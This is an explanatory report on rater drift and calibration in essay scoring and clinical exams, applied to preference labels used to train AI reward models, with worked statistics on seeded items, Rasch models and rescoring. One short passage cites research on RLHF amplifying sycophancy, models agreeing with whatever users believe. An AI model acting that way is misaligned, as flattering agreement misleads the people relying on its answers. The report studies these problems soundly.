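# Rater calibration and drift: what essay scoring, medical coding and content moderation can teach AI preference labelling

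## What is rater drift, and why does it matter for AI preference labels?

Rater drift is a change over time in how a person applies a scoring standard. A rater may score essays, code medical records, decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules or pick the better of two answers from an AI system. Employers train raters to a common standard before the work starts. Over the following hours, days or months, some raters grow stricter, some make more mistakes and some begin to reward different things, although the written standard has stayed the same. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, studied essay scoring for an admissions test that many American graduate schools use. They describe drift as a change in how raters interpret and use existing scoring criteria.

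### How a preference label trains a model

A preference label records which of two or more AI answers a rater judged better. Developers collect these labels because they cannot write a formula for what people want from an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert therefore calls preference data a proxy signal.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on selected prompts and responses. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a numerical score. The difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wider gap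 means the rater is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. In the last stage, developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The usual reading of this procedure assumes a fixed target. Each pair of answers has some stable probability of one beating the other, individual labels scatter around it, and enough labels average the scatter away. Drift breaks the assumption, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out what follows. Suppose that raters would normally choose answer A over answer B with probability p. In a fraction f of the labels the standard has moved, and there the probability is p + δ. The reward model receives only the mixture:

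p + fδ

If raters are evenly split between responses A and B (p = 0.5), and drift raises the chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the labels, A wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. A reward model that fits this figure exactly scores A about 0.12 higher than B instead of scoring them equally. The last stage of training can enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, the odds of the language model producing A rather than B rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting point. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, because it only makes the estimate of 53% more precise.

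Nobody in this chain decided that A should win, and the guidelines did not require it. The numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stress and distressing material shift what raters reward, but they offer no direct evidence that this has happened to preference raters. Their arithmetic would hold equally if the shift came from boredom or from habits picked up from colleagues.

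The general route from labels to model behaviour is better supported. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces models' tendency to agree with whatever the user believes to the distribution of human preferences rather than to a failure of reward modelling. That is a standing bias, not drift, but a bias that appeared halfway through collection would reach the model in the same way.

A changing standard also makes comparisons between periods unreliable. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) notes that if a test question is used on two occasions and the scoring changes in between, the estimate of how much students improved is biased. The same bias can arise when a developer compares this month's win rate for a new model with last quarter's win rate for an older one.

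### Where the evidence comes from

There is little research on rater drift in preference labelling. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists drift during and after labelling among the weaknesses of preference data, but most measurements of drift come from older kinds of work: essay scoring, medical coding and content moderation.

Essay-scoring programmes pay people to score students' written answers on a fixed scale. For the scoring to be fair, an essay must earn the same score in the first week as in the last. Medical coders read patient records and assign standard codes to diagnoses and procedures, which hospitals use for billing and health agencies use for statistics. Content moderators judge posts, images and videos against a platform's written rules, often quickly and in large numbers. Their working conditions may be the most similar to those of preference labellers,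 since AI companies also rely on outside vendors to staff labelling and evaluation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public sources do not show how far the two workforces overlap.

Relevant research also includes studies of clinical examiners who score medical students on practical tasks, trained interviewers who grade patients' symptoms on clinical rating scales, and observers who code behaviour from video in psychology studies.

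### The vocabulary of a common standard

A rubric is the set of written criteria that raters apply, and its wording affects how much their scoring can drift. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* reproduces a rubric line from Leacock, Gonzalez and Conarroe (2014) that reserved a score of 3 for a "thorough and accurate" explanation with at least two supporting details from the passage. Two raters can agree on the number of details by counting them, but they may disagree about what is "thorough", and a rater's idea of it can change without the rater noticing.

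An anchor example is an item with an agreed score or label that shows raters what a point on the standard looks like, which leaves them less room for interpretation. In essay scoring, the anchors might include an essay that earns a 3 and one that just misses it. In a preference task, an anchor would be a pair of answers with an agreed winner and, ideally, the reason it won.

Calibration means bringing raters to a common standard and checking that they meet it. The check may be a calibration test, in which raters must do well enough on a short set of items with agreed answers before they start work, or a calibration meeting, in which raters judge the same items and discuss their differences. Wendler and colleagues say a calibration set should show that raters have learned the rubric and can score accurately at every point of the scale. This report does not use the word in its statistical and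 machine-learning sense, in which a forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than others on the same items, and leniency is the tendency to score higher. Drift is any change over time in a rater's severity, accuracy or use of the criteria. If the team rewrites the rubric, scores will change because raters follow the new text, and this does not count as drift. Anyone looking for drift in a long run of labels therefore needs the date of every change to the guidelines.

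Agreement is how often raters give the same answer as each other, and accuracy is how often a rater gives the agreed answer on items that have one. Older papers used "reliability" for both. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, used it for an observer's match with agreed codings, which is accuracy. Kazdin (1977), in *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, used it for agreement between observers.

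Accuracy can only be measured against an agreed answer, and some preference tasks have none. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants which of two answers they would rather receive, based on their own taste. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. In the other 24, nobody can say which judgement was wrong. The 68% figure does not establish drift either, because drift requires a pattern over time and people who waver at random could produce it too.

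### Severity, accuracy and the weight of each criterion

When a rater's severity drifts, their scores shift up or down overall. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, treats this as one component of rater drift and notes that some raters' severity stays stable while others' changes gradually.

It is hard to tell a stricter examiner from a weaker run of candidates. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, separated the two in a practical exam for medical students. Examiners scored filmed performances between live candidates, and the same film came early in the sequence for some examiners and late for others. On a scale from 6 to 27, the films averaged 19.9 when they came early and 18.6 when they came late. Because the films were identical, the difference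 must come from the examiners. The effect was small, and a regression over all the exam's scores, including those of live candidates, did not detect a trend. The direction of drift also varies between exams. Yeates and colleagues cite one earlier exam in which scores rose by 0.88% per station and another in which they fell by 0.14%.

A rater can become less accurate without becoming harsher or more lenient overall. If a rater starts scoring two essays a point too high and two a point too low, their average stays the same but they make four more errors. Taplin and Reid trained 18 students to code family interactions on video until they matched the agreed codings at least 70% of the time on two consecutive days. When training ended and the students believed they were producing real data, their agreement with those codings immediately fell by an average of 16%, then stayed roughly level.

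A rater's accuracy can also change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks individual crowd workers as they each label 200 images. One worker's accuracy rose over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, fell in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose this worker because the pattern was so distinct, so the example doesn't show how common such changes are.

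The third kind of drift concerns the weight that a rater gives to each criterion. Someone who must reduce accuracy, clarity and tone to a single verdict trades them against each other, and the rate of exchange can shift. Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company, reports that across several administrations its essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits of writing and moderately more lenient on others. Because the raters scored each trait separately, the analysts could see the opposite movements. (They also put the cumulative effect on students at less than one scaled score point, on tests with score ranges of 432–582 points, so drift is not always worth much alarm.)

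A preference label doesn't score each trait separately. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They are concerned with differences between raters, but one rater's interpretation can also change over time. This kind of drift probably matters most when raters compare answers. A rater who has only become stricter may mark both answers down and still pick the same winner, but one who has started to value warmth over correctness may pick a different one.

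Another way to classify these changes is by their pattern. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001), which gave psychometricians the acronym, does this with categories such as practice and fatigue effects or a growing reliance on the middle of the scale.

### One rater or the whole team

When one rater drifts, comparing their ratings with those of other raters can reveal it. In *Good role models?*, a video study of how parents brush their teeth, every examiner passed a demanding calibration test before coding began. A second calibrated examiner later recoded ten randomly chosen videos without knowing the first results, and the comparison showed that the examiner coding brushing movements had drifted.

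Shared drift happens when a whole team's scoring moves in the same direction, and comparing raters with each other can miss it entirely. Suppose two raters score ten essays and give each one its agreed score. A month later they score the same essays again, and both place the same four one point too low and get the other six right. Their scores still match each other on all ten, so a supervisor who compares the two raters sees 100% agreement. But each rater now matches the agreed score on only six essays, so their accuracy has fallen to 60%, and the average score has dropped by 0.4 points.

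Other versions of the same month look quite different to that supervisor:

| A month later | Agreement | Accuracy, rater A | Accuracy, rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both score the same four essays too low | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Only B scores four essays too low | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| A scores four too low, B a different four | 20% | 60% | 60% |

Rater B is equally inaccurate in every row, but agreement ranges from 20% to 100%. Kazdin warns that investigators should trust an agreement figure, however they compute it, only after ruling out the biases that can distort it.

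Common practice in preference training makes the blind spot worse. Ghafouri and colleagues describe how developers train reward models on the majority label and filter out or downweight items on which raters disagree. This limits some of the damage when one rater drifts, but when a whole team drifts together, the raters still agree, so their labels pass the filter and look like the cleanest data in the set. How often this happens is an empirical question. The ten essays show only that agreement could not reveal it.

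### Two questions to keep apart

Much of the advice on recalibration confuses two questions that need different data. The first is how long a calibrated rater stays accurate, which requires repeatedly testing the rater on items with agreed answers. The second is how fast raters diverge from each other, which requires only that two or more raters judge the same items, without an answer key.

When two raters disagree on an item with a single accepted answer, at least one of them is wrong, so if they agree on 80% of items, their average accuracy can be no higher than 90%. But raters can agree perfectly and still be inaccurate, like the two in the example, who still agreed with each other after each had lost 40 percentage points of accuracy.

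## How do essay-scoring programmes hold raters to one standard?

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests American school students in reading, mathematics and other subjects. Raters score the essays and short answers against a rubric. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency that runs NAEP, publishes each step of the scoring procedure. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which scores the GRE essays, follows similar steps but is stricter about testing raters before each shift.

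Both programmes have to judge raters from small samples of their work, because no supervisor can read more than a fraction of it. By NCES's count, 128 raters scored 2,062,555 open-ended mathematics responses in 2022, or about 16,000 each. The NCES schedule dates that work from 11 April to 18 May, so each rater scored roughly 575 responses per weekday.

### Choosing and scoring the sample responses

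Every NAEP question has its own rubric, except in writing, where raters use a general six-point one. Before scoring starts, experts collect real student responses and agree on a score for each. Notes on these training papers explain why each earned its score.

The experts then divide the papers into anchor examples, practice papers that raters score and discuss, and a test set that each rater scores alone. ETS sets aside more papers as seeded items for live scoring. McClellan (2010) writes in *Constructed-Response Scoring* that at least two experts independently verify the score on each seeded item.

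All the later checks depend on these agreed scores. If the experts misjudge a test paper, a rater who applies the rubric correctly will be marked wrong, and retraining will teach that rater the experts' mistake. A set of typical responses also gives raters little help with an unusual one, so ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) includes examples of atypical responses.

### Training and qualifying

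NAEP trains its trainers first, then supervisors, then raters, according to NCES's *Training for Scoring of NAEP Items* (2022). Raters work in teams of 10 to 12. Each team learns one question and scores every response to it before moving on to the next, which NCES says lets raters concentrate on a single question. Trainers and supervisors record each scoring decision they make, and staff review that record before anyone scores the question again in a later year.

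This arrangement also gives raters less time to drift. The 2022 mathematics assessment had 282 open-ended questions, with an average of about 7,300 responses each. At 575 responses per rater per day, a team would finish an average question in just over a day. Raters on a labelling project that keeps the same guidelines for months have much longer to drift.

In the usual training McClellan describes, raters first study responses with known scores and learn the reasons for them. They may then score some responses together or discuss them as a group. Next, each rater scores a set alone. The trainer then asks for everyone's scores, reveals the agreed ones and explains them. In online courses, written commentaries replace the discussion.

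NAEP raters must then pass a calibration test on every question that calls for a long answer, and on some of the more complex short ones. As NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008) explains, staff prepare two sets of 10 to 12 papers that cover the whole range of scores. In some subjects they include stronger and weaker papers within the same score, such as a high 2 and a low 2. The pass mark depends on how many scores are possible:

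| Possible scores on the question | Exact matches required |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 70% |

Exact matches are harder on a longer scale, which probably explains the lower pass marks. Even so, a rater on a four-point question can start work after getting three papers in ten wrong, and the percentage counts a miss by one point the same as a miss by three. If a rater fails, the trainer can offer more training, let the rater score on probation under closer supervision, or ask for the rater's removal from the question or the whole project.

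### Calibration after a break and before a shift

Passing the test shows only that a rater could apply the rubric on the day of training, so both programmes repeat the check. NCES's *Calibration* (2008) requires teams to recalibrate after any sustained break, such as lunch, and whenever the trainer sees a need. The trainer picks about 10 to 20 papers for every rater to score. These can target a problem that supervisors have noticed in the team's recent scoring. The trainer then reviews the results and, if necessary, goes back over the rubric with the team.

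In an earlier version of the rule, described in NCES's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (2007), teams usually scored five to ten responses at the start of a shift and after any break longer than fifteen minutes. For new questions, supervisors built these sets from responses that raters had already scored, choosing ones whose scores they considered correct. This is quick, but it makes the standard depend on the supervisor's judgement. A supervisor who had become lenient along with the team would tend to choose responses that had been scored too leniently. Responses scored in an earlier year, which NAEP also uses, avoid this problem.

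Neither version sets a pass mark, so a NAEP recalibration resembles a calibration meeting more than a test. At ETS it is a test. McClellan reports that raters must recalibrate at the start of every shift, and anyone who falls short gets retraining and one more attempt. A second failure bars the rater from scoring for that shift. (ETS researchers have since questioned whether GRE raters need a test every day.)

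Under the NAEP approach, a trainer can notice a misreading that several raters share and correct it immediately, but the trainer also decides whether a weak rater goes back to work. The ETS rule removes that discretion but bases the decision on a short test, whose result can be wrong.

Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, measured how well calibration tests predict later accuracy. Forty-five raters scored a calibration set of 75 responses to a retired GRE essay question, then another 100 responses that stood in for ordinary work. Experts had already set the correct scores for all the responses. Raters who were more accurate on the calibration set tended to be more accurate on the later responses, and longer tests predicted exact agreement better than shorter ones. But even tests of 10 responses had what Ricker-Pedley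 calls a reasonable correlation with later accuracy. They gave the same pass-or-fail result as the 75-response test 87% of the time, which would mean a different result for about six of 45 raters.

Longer tests misjudge fewer raters. Suppose the pass mark is 70% and all responses are equally difficult. A rater who would match the agreed score on 60% of responses in the long run still has a 38% chance of passing a 10-response test, while a rater whose long-run rate is 80% has a 12% chance of failing it. With 75 responses, those error rates fall to about 4% and 2%. Allowing a second attempt helps both raters. If retraining changes nothing, the weaker rater's chance of passing at least one of two 10-response tests is 62%, up from 38% for a single test.

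Ricker-Pedley also examined a stricter rule that allowed raters no discrepant scores (scores far from the correct one) during calibration. Results under this rule correlated better with later exact agreement, but on the shorter tests the rule was much worse at sorting raters into passes and fails. This is understandable, since a single discrepant score would fail a rater on a test of only 10 responses.

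Ricker-Pedley concluded that calibration is useful for screening raters, but called for more research on pass marks and on less controlled conditions. The study used one essay question and measured how well the calibration test predicted raters' accuracy. Good raters may do well on both sets because they are already good, so the correlation doesn't show that taking the test made anyone more accurate. Much of the rest of the procedure has even less research behind it. Joe, Tocci and colleagues (2013), ETS staff who built a similar system for scoring classroom teaching, say in *Foundations of Observation* that only limited research supports the processes they recommend.

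### Checks during live scoring

Another weakness of calibration tests is that raters know they are being tested. Seeded items avoid this. ETS experts choose clear examples of every score and of the common types of response, then mix them into the ordinary work, making them as hard to spot as possible. When a rater scores one incorrectly, the scoring leader discusses it with the rater and checks more of that rater's work.

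Because each seeded item has an agreed score, the results can reveal shared drift. But McClellan points out that the set of seeded items is usually small and leaves out borderline cases. A rater who has started giving a 3 to essays on the border between 3 and 4 could still score every clear 4 correctly. Raters may also come to recognise the items in a small set.

Scoring leaders also reread ordinary responses after raters have scored them, which ETS calls backscoring and NAEP calls backreading. NCES's *Backreading* (2008) sets a target of at least 5% of all work each day, starting with raters who struggled in training. Supervisors begin before errors accumulate. This is the most informative check on an individual rater, because the supervisor can ask why the rater gave a particular score and correct any misunderstanding.

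Having supervisors recheck 5% of responses is less suited to detecting small changes. For a rater who scores 575 responses a day, 5% is about 29. If the rater gets 10% of responses wrong, the supervisor can expect to find about three errors. If the rate rises to 15%, the supervisor can expect about four, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance in a single day. Supervisors also see the assigned score as they read, which may make them more likely to accept it when a response is borderline. And a supervisor whose standard has shifted with the team's will approve the drifted scores.

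Double scoring, in which two raters score the same response, includes the borderline cases that seeded items leave out. NAEP sends a random 5% of responses to a second rater in its large assessments (about 1,000 of 20,000 for a typical question) and 25% in its smaller ones (about 500 of 2,000). McClellan considers agreement on difficult cases indispensable for judging whether training has worked. But double scoring measures only agreement, and the Center for Assessment warns that agreement cannot establish how much rater inaccuracy there is, or of what type.

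NAEP's history shows how much agreement figures depend on scoring procedure. In 2002, two or more raters commonly discussed each response to a difficult writing question before scoring it, but by 2007 every rater scored alone. According to NCES's *Writing Interrater Agreement*, the agreement statistics for the two years differ significantly, mainly because of this change. Anyone who compared the figures without knowing this could wrongly conclude that the raters themselves had changed.

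To compare one year's scoring with another's, programmes also have current raters rescore old responses, which Donoghue and Sgammato describe as common practice.

### When a rater falls short

If a rater makes an error, the scoring leader usually goes through the student's response with them, explains the agreed score and corrects any wrong scores found in the rereading. When several NAEP raters need the same correction, NCES advises supervisors to stop the scoring and retrain the group with examples of student work.

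In telephone interviews for *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* (Wendler, Leusner and colleagues, 2019), 36 ETS raters described what makes feedback on their scoring useful. They wanted it to be immediate and concise, and to explain why a score was wrong. Less experienced raters wanted it more often. Because these are raters' opinions, they don't show which feedback makes raters more accurate.

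If the problem persists, ETS can remove the rater from live scoring, cancel every score that rater has assigned and have other raters score the responses again. McClellan notes that this takes a lot of time and resources, so the scoring leader first consults the team responsible for the test. NAEP's planners leave open days in the schedule, where possible, in case they need to rescore.

Cancelling all of a rater's scores makes sense if the rater never understood the rubric, but if the rater began well and then drifted, it also discards sound scores. To rescore only the affected essays, a programme needs to estimate when the drift began, which requires dated results from seeded items or second readings.

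### Current practice and automated scoring

Some of these documents are old. NCES last updated its page on recalibration after breaks in 2008. Its later overview, which has scoring figures up to 2023, still describes qualifying tests, second scoring and 5% backreading, but does not repeat the rule about breaks. ETS's 2021 guidance also keeps qualifying tests, rater monitoring, retraining and the cancelling of unreliable scores, but it does not prescribe one method or pass mark for every programme. Under that guidance, each programme chooses according to the stakes, the cost and the role of the written responses in the final score. McClellan's account of testing before every shift is therefore best read as a description of ETS practice in 2010, not as a universal ETS rule today.

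Automated scoring has changed what human raters do. In 2010, McClellan wrote that high-stakes tests customarily used it to provide a second score after a human rater had given the first. Texas has since given software a larger role. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (Texas Education Agency, 2024) describes a scoring engine that passes responses to human raters when its confidence in a score is low. The agency found that the engine performed poorly on those responses, and took this as a sign that the right ones were being passed on.

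NAEP relied on human raters for longer. In a 2023 contest to score answers to its mathematics questions, the winning scoring engines agreed with human raters about as well as two human raters agreed with each other (IES, *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results*, 2023). *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card* (Soldner and Muldoon, 2026) then announced that NAEP would introduce automated scoring in that year's reading assessment, but did not say how software and people would divide the work. Scoring for 2026 was nearly complete by May, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing Board Meeting* (2026), and the main results are due in early 2027.

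Automated scoring engines still depend on human raters. According to the National Academies, they use statistical and linguistic methods to model the scores that people assign. If the raters had become lenient by the time they scored the training responses, the engine would learn that lenient standard, much as a reward model learns from drifted preference labels.

A system like the one in Texas also gives human raters a larger share of difficult responses, on which they are likely to disagree more often. Agreement may therefore drop after a programme adopts such a system, even if its raters haven't drifted. The usual seeded items also become less representative of the responses raters see, since experts choose those items for being clear.

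## How is drift measured?

If a rater's average essay score falls from 3.4 in the first week of scoring to 3.1 in the third, the rater may have become stricter, or the third week's essays may have been weaker. The same problem arises with preference labels. If a rater chooses the longer of two answers more often in March than in January, the rater's taste may have changed, or the model may have started to write better long answers. To tell these explanations apart, analysts need something that stayed the same between the two dates.

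### Separating the rater from the items

Seeded items are the most direct way to measure drift. Their agreed scores do not change, so if a rater starts scoring them lower by more than chance would explain, the rater has changed. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, applied this idea to an exam that American high-school students take for college credit. Each essay in that exam gets only one rating, so raters do not normally score the same essays. Before the scoring session, a panel of experienced raters chose benchmark essays and agreed on their scores. The researchers gave copies to the raters during the session. They also recorded when each rater started and finished every packet of essays, so they knew roughly when each score was given.

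Random assignment also helps, because it gives every rater essays of about the same average quality. A rater whose average score drops while colleagues' averages hold steady has probably become stricter. If essay scores have a standard deviation of one point and a rater scores 400 essays a week, chance moves that rater's weekly average by only about 0.05 points. But random assignment equalises only the essays scored in the same week. If everyone's average falls in week three, the essays may be weaker rather than the raters stricter. A programme can reduce this problem by mixing early and late essays before assigning them.

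When two raters score the same essay, its quality cannot explain a difference between their scores. If rater A used to score 0.1 points below rater B and now scores 0.4 points below, at least one of them has changed how they score. A third rater who shares essays with both can help show which one changed. A programme can also have current raters score some papers from an earlier period, since the quality of those papers cannot have changed.

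| Method | What stays the same | Can it reveal one rater's drift? | Can it reveal shared drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded items | The items and their agreed scores | Yes, with enough items | Yes |
| Random assignment within a week | The average quality of each rater's work | Yes, relative to colleagues | No |
| Overlapping raters within a week | The items that both raters score | Yes, relative to colleagues | No |
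| Rescoring old items | The items | Only if each rater rescores enough of them | Yes |

### A model with a term for rater severity

Raters often score different essays on different questions, with only partial overlap. Analysts then need to estimate the quality of the writing, the difficulty of the questions and the severity of the raters together. A common tool for this is the many-facet Rasch model. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, introduces it as an extension of the basic Rasch model, which typically has only two variables, the person and the test item. The extended model adds the rater:

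log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − item difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

P_k is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next score down. The ratio P_k / P_(k−1) is the odds of the higher score against the lower one. The logarithm converts those odds to units called logits, in which the four terms add and subtract. A value of zero means the two scores are equally likely.

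Ability is the quality of the student's writing, and it raises the odds of the higher score. The other three terms lower them. Item difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a particular question. If raters score each part of the rubric separately, it can be the difficulty of that part, as in Wind (2012), *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment*. Rater severity is how much the rater lowers all scores. Step difficulty is how hard it is to move from a score of k−1 to a score of k. Each step has its own value because, for example, moving from 3 to 4 may take a much better essay than moving from 1 to 2.

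A small example shows how a change in severity, measured in logits, affects scores. The scale runs from 1 to 3, the first step has a difficulty of −1 logit and the second +1, and the student's ability equals the item's difficulty plus the rater's severity. The model predicts a score of 1 in 21% of cases, 2 in 58% and 3 in 21%, for an average of 2.0. If the rater becomes half a logit more severe, the percentages change to 33%, 55% and 12%, and the average falls to about 1.8.

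Software finds the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. Analysts can then adjust for each rater's severity and compare students who had different raters.

The model can separate a rater's severity from the students' ability only if something connects the raters. Suppose raters A and B share no essays and the essays were not assigned at random. If B's severity and the ability of every student B scored were both raised by half a logit, the two changes would cancel and every prediction would stay the same. More data of this kind could not settle which values are right. Shared essays remove the ambiguity, because raising the ability of a student whom both raters scored would also change the predictions for A.

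In *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment* (Eckes, 2020), nine raters and one expert each marked every answer that 200 people gave to 15 short questions in a German listening test. Eckes set the expert's severity at zero and measured each rater's severity relative to it. He measured accuracy separately, scoring each rater's mark 1 if it matched the expert's and 0 if it did not. The raters differed significantly in severity, although less than raters usually do when they assess writing or speaking. Their accuracy was high overall but varied between them. In routine use of the test, only one rater marks each person's answers, on the assumption that experienced, trained raters hardly differ.

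The model accounts for few of the ways raters can go wrong. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes each rater as an independent expert with a specific amount of severity. As *A Differential Index Measuring Rater’s Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out, this means that better students always have a higher chance of passing, however severe the rater. A rater who ranks essays in the wrong order breaks that assumption, but the severity estimate alone won't reveal it. Analysts therefore also check fit, which is how closely a rater's scores match the model's predictions.

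### Letting severity change over time

The equation above gives each rater one severity for the whole project. To measure drift, analysts divide the project into periods and estimate a severity for each rater in each period. It helps to write that severity as three parts:

severity of rater r in period t = r's overall severity + the whole team's shift in period t + r's own shift in period t

The last part is a rater-by-time effect, a change in one rater that the rest of the team does not share. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, used the many-facet approach to look for such effects in the 2002 scoring of the same college-credit English exam. They looked at more than severity and found that some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring progressed, while others changed how they used particular scores on the scale.

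Analysts have to test for these effects specifically, because a rater's overall record can look normal. *Differential Rater Functioning* (Engelhard, 2008) gives an example involving students' gender instead of time. One rater on the exam had ordinary fit statistics but gave male students' essays an average of 5.33, where the model predicted 4.56, and female students' essays an average of 4.83, where it predicted 5.13. Changes over time can cancel out in the same way. A rater who is half a logit too lenient in the first half of a project and half a logit too severe in the second will have normal severity overall.

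Engelhard treated differences of at least two standard errors as significant. About one unbiased rater in 20 would reach that threshold by chance, so any large team will produce some false alarms. He recommends examining each suspect rater's scores in detail and being cautious about routine statistical corrections.

In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested detection methods on simulated raters whose drift they knew in advance. The methods were useful for finding raters who changed their use of the extremes or the middle of the scale, especially when the effects were moderate or large. They also kept false alarms close to the expected rate. They were much worse at finding practice and fatigue effects, and had a better-than-even chance of detecting them only when the effects were very large. Finding no fatigue effect with this kind of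 analysis is therefore weak evidence that raters did not tire.

Shorter periods show more precisely when a rater's severity changed, but they leave fewer scores for estimating severity in each period.

A shift shared by the whole team is harder to estimate than a shift in one rater. If every rater's severity in week three rises by half a logit, and so does the ability of every student whose essay arrived that week, the changes cancel and every prediction stays the same. Double scoring within the week does not help, because both raters have shifted by the same amount. Analysts need a link between the weeks, such as seeded items, rescored papers or raters whose severity they have good reason to think is stable.

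### Splitting the variation by source

The Rasch model estimates a severity for each rater. Generalizability theory instead estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as students, questions and raters. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains it with a hypothetical writing test in which every student answers every question and every rater scores every answer. The statistical analysis splits the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, into seven parts:

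| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Some students write better than others | 0.25 |
| Some questions are harder than others | 0.06 |
| Some raters are more severe than others | 0.02 |
| Students rank differently on different questions | 0.15 |
| Raters rank the students differently | 0.04 |
| Raters' severity depends on the question | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

The total is 0.64, so differences in overall severity account for only about 3% of it. The choice of questions matters much more.

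A student's final score is usually an average over several questions and raters, which reduces the error. To calculate the remaining error, analysts divide each part of the variance that involves raters by the number of raters, each part that involves questions by the number of questions, and each part that involves both by both numbers. In Brennan's example, three questions and two raters give an error variance of 0.12, or a standard error of 0.35 score points. Using more than three raters would reduce the error only slightly.

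The same method can include time. If the same raters score the same essays in January and again in June, analysts can estimate how much of the variance comes from drift shared by all the raters and how much comes from individual raters changing by different amounts. Suppose the shared part is 0.01 and the individual part is 0.02. Averaging the scores of four raters reduces the individual part to 0.005, but the shared part stays at 0.01 however many raters the programme hires.

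A variance describes the whole group, so it does not identify which rater has changed. It is more useful for judging a procedure. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) used it this way in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, which studied score corrections for rater severity in a clinical skills exam for US medical licensing. Estimates of severity from one point in time could become substantially less useful over the following months, and in some cases the corrections became counterproductive. For example, suppose a rater is half a point too strict in January and the programme adds half a point to their scores. If the rater has returned to the average by June, the same correction makes their scores half a point too high.

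### Rescoring papers from an earlier year

In trend rescoring, today's raters score a sample of papers that other raters scored in an earlier year. The Center for Assessment describes the simplest version, in which the programme compares the two groups' average scores, calls the difference drift, and adjusts the new year's scores by that amount. This makes the two years comparable, but it does not show which group was more accurate. If the earlier raters were too lenient, the adjusted scores will be too lenient as well.

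How programmes select papers for rescoring can also distort the result. They often choose papers by their original scores, for example by taking an equal number from each score, because a random sample may contain too few papers with a rare score to check how raters handle it. This fixes the distribution of the original scores but not of the new ones. Common tests treat both as free to vary, and Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) calculated in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that both exact agreement and the usual comparison of averages can then be seriously misleading.

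*Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example with two scores, which can stand for pass and fail. In the original year, 80% of papers pass. When a second rater scores them that year, 90% of the passes pass again and 40% of the fails now pass. Out of 100 papers, the second rater passes 72 plus 8, or 80, so the pass rate stays the same.

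Now suppose a later team scores in exactly the same way, so there is no drift. The result still depends on how many original passes the programme put in the sample. The first three rows below follow the example from McClellan and colleagues, and the last applies the same rates to an even split. Kappa measures agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

| Original passes in the sample | Passes on rescoring | Apparent change in the raters | Exact agreement | Kappa |
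|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | None | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 85% | Stricter | 87% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 75% | More lenient | 81% | 0.525 |
| 50% | 65% | Much more lenient | 75% | 0.50 |

Borderline papers cause this. Some papers failed because they were unlucky in their first rater and will pass with another, while some passed because they were lucky. In a representative sample the two groups cancel out, but a sample with extra fails contains more unlucky papers, so its pass rate rises on rescoring. Kappa does not solve the problem, because it also changes when the raters have not. In the second row it falls while exact agreement rises.

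A poorly chosen sample can also hide real drift. Suppose that, on a second scoring, the earlier raters would pass 90% of the original passes and 40% of the original fails, while a later team passes only 75% and 25%. If the sample is split evenly between original passes and fails, the later team passes half the papers. This matches the original pass rate, even though the team is 15 percentage points stricter with both groups. McClellan and colleagues warn that some samples leave a test with effectively no power to detect a change.

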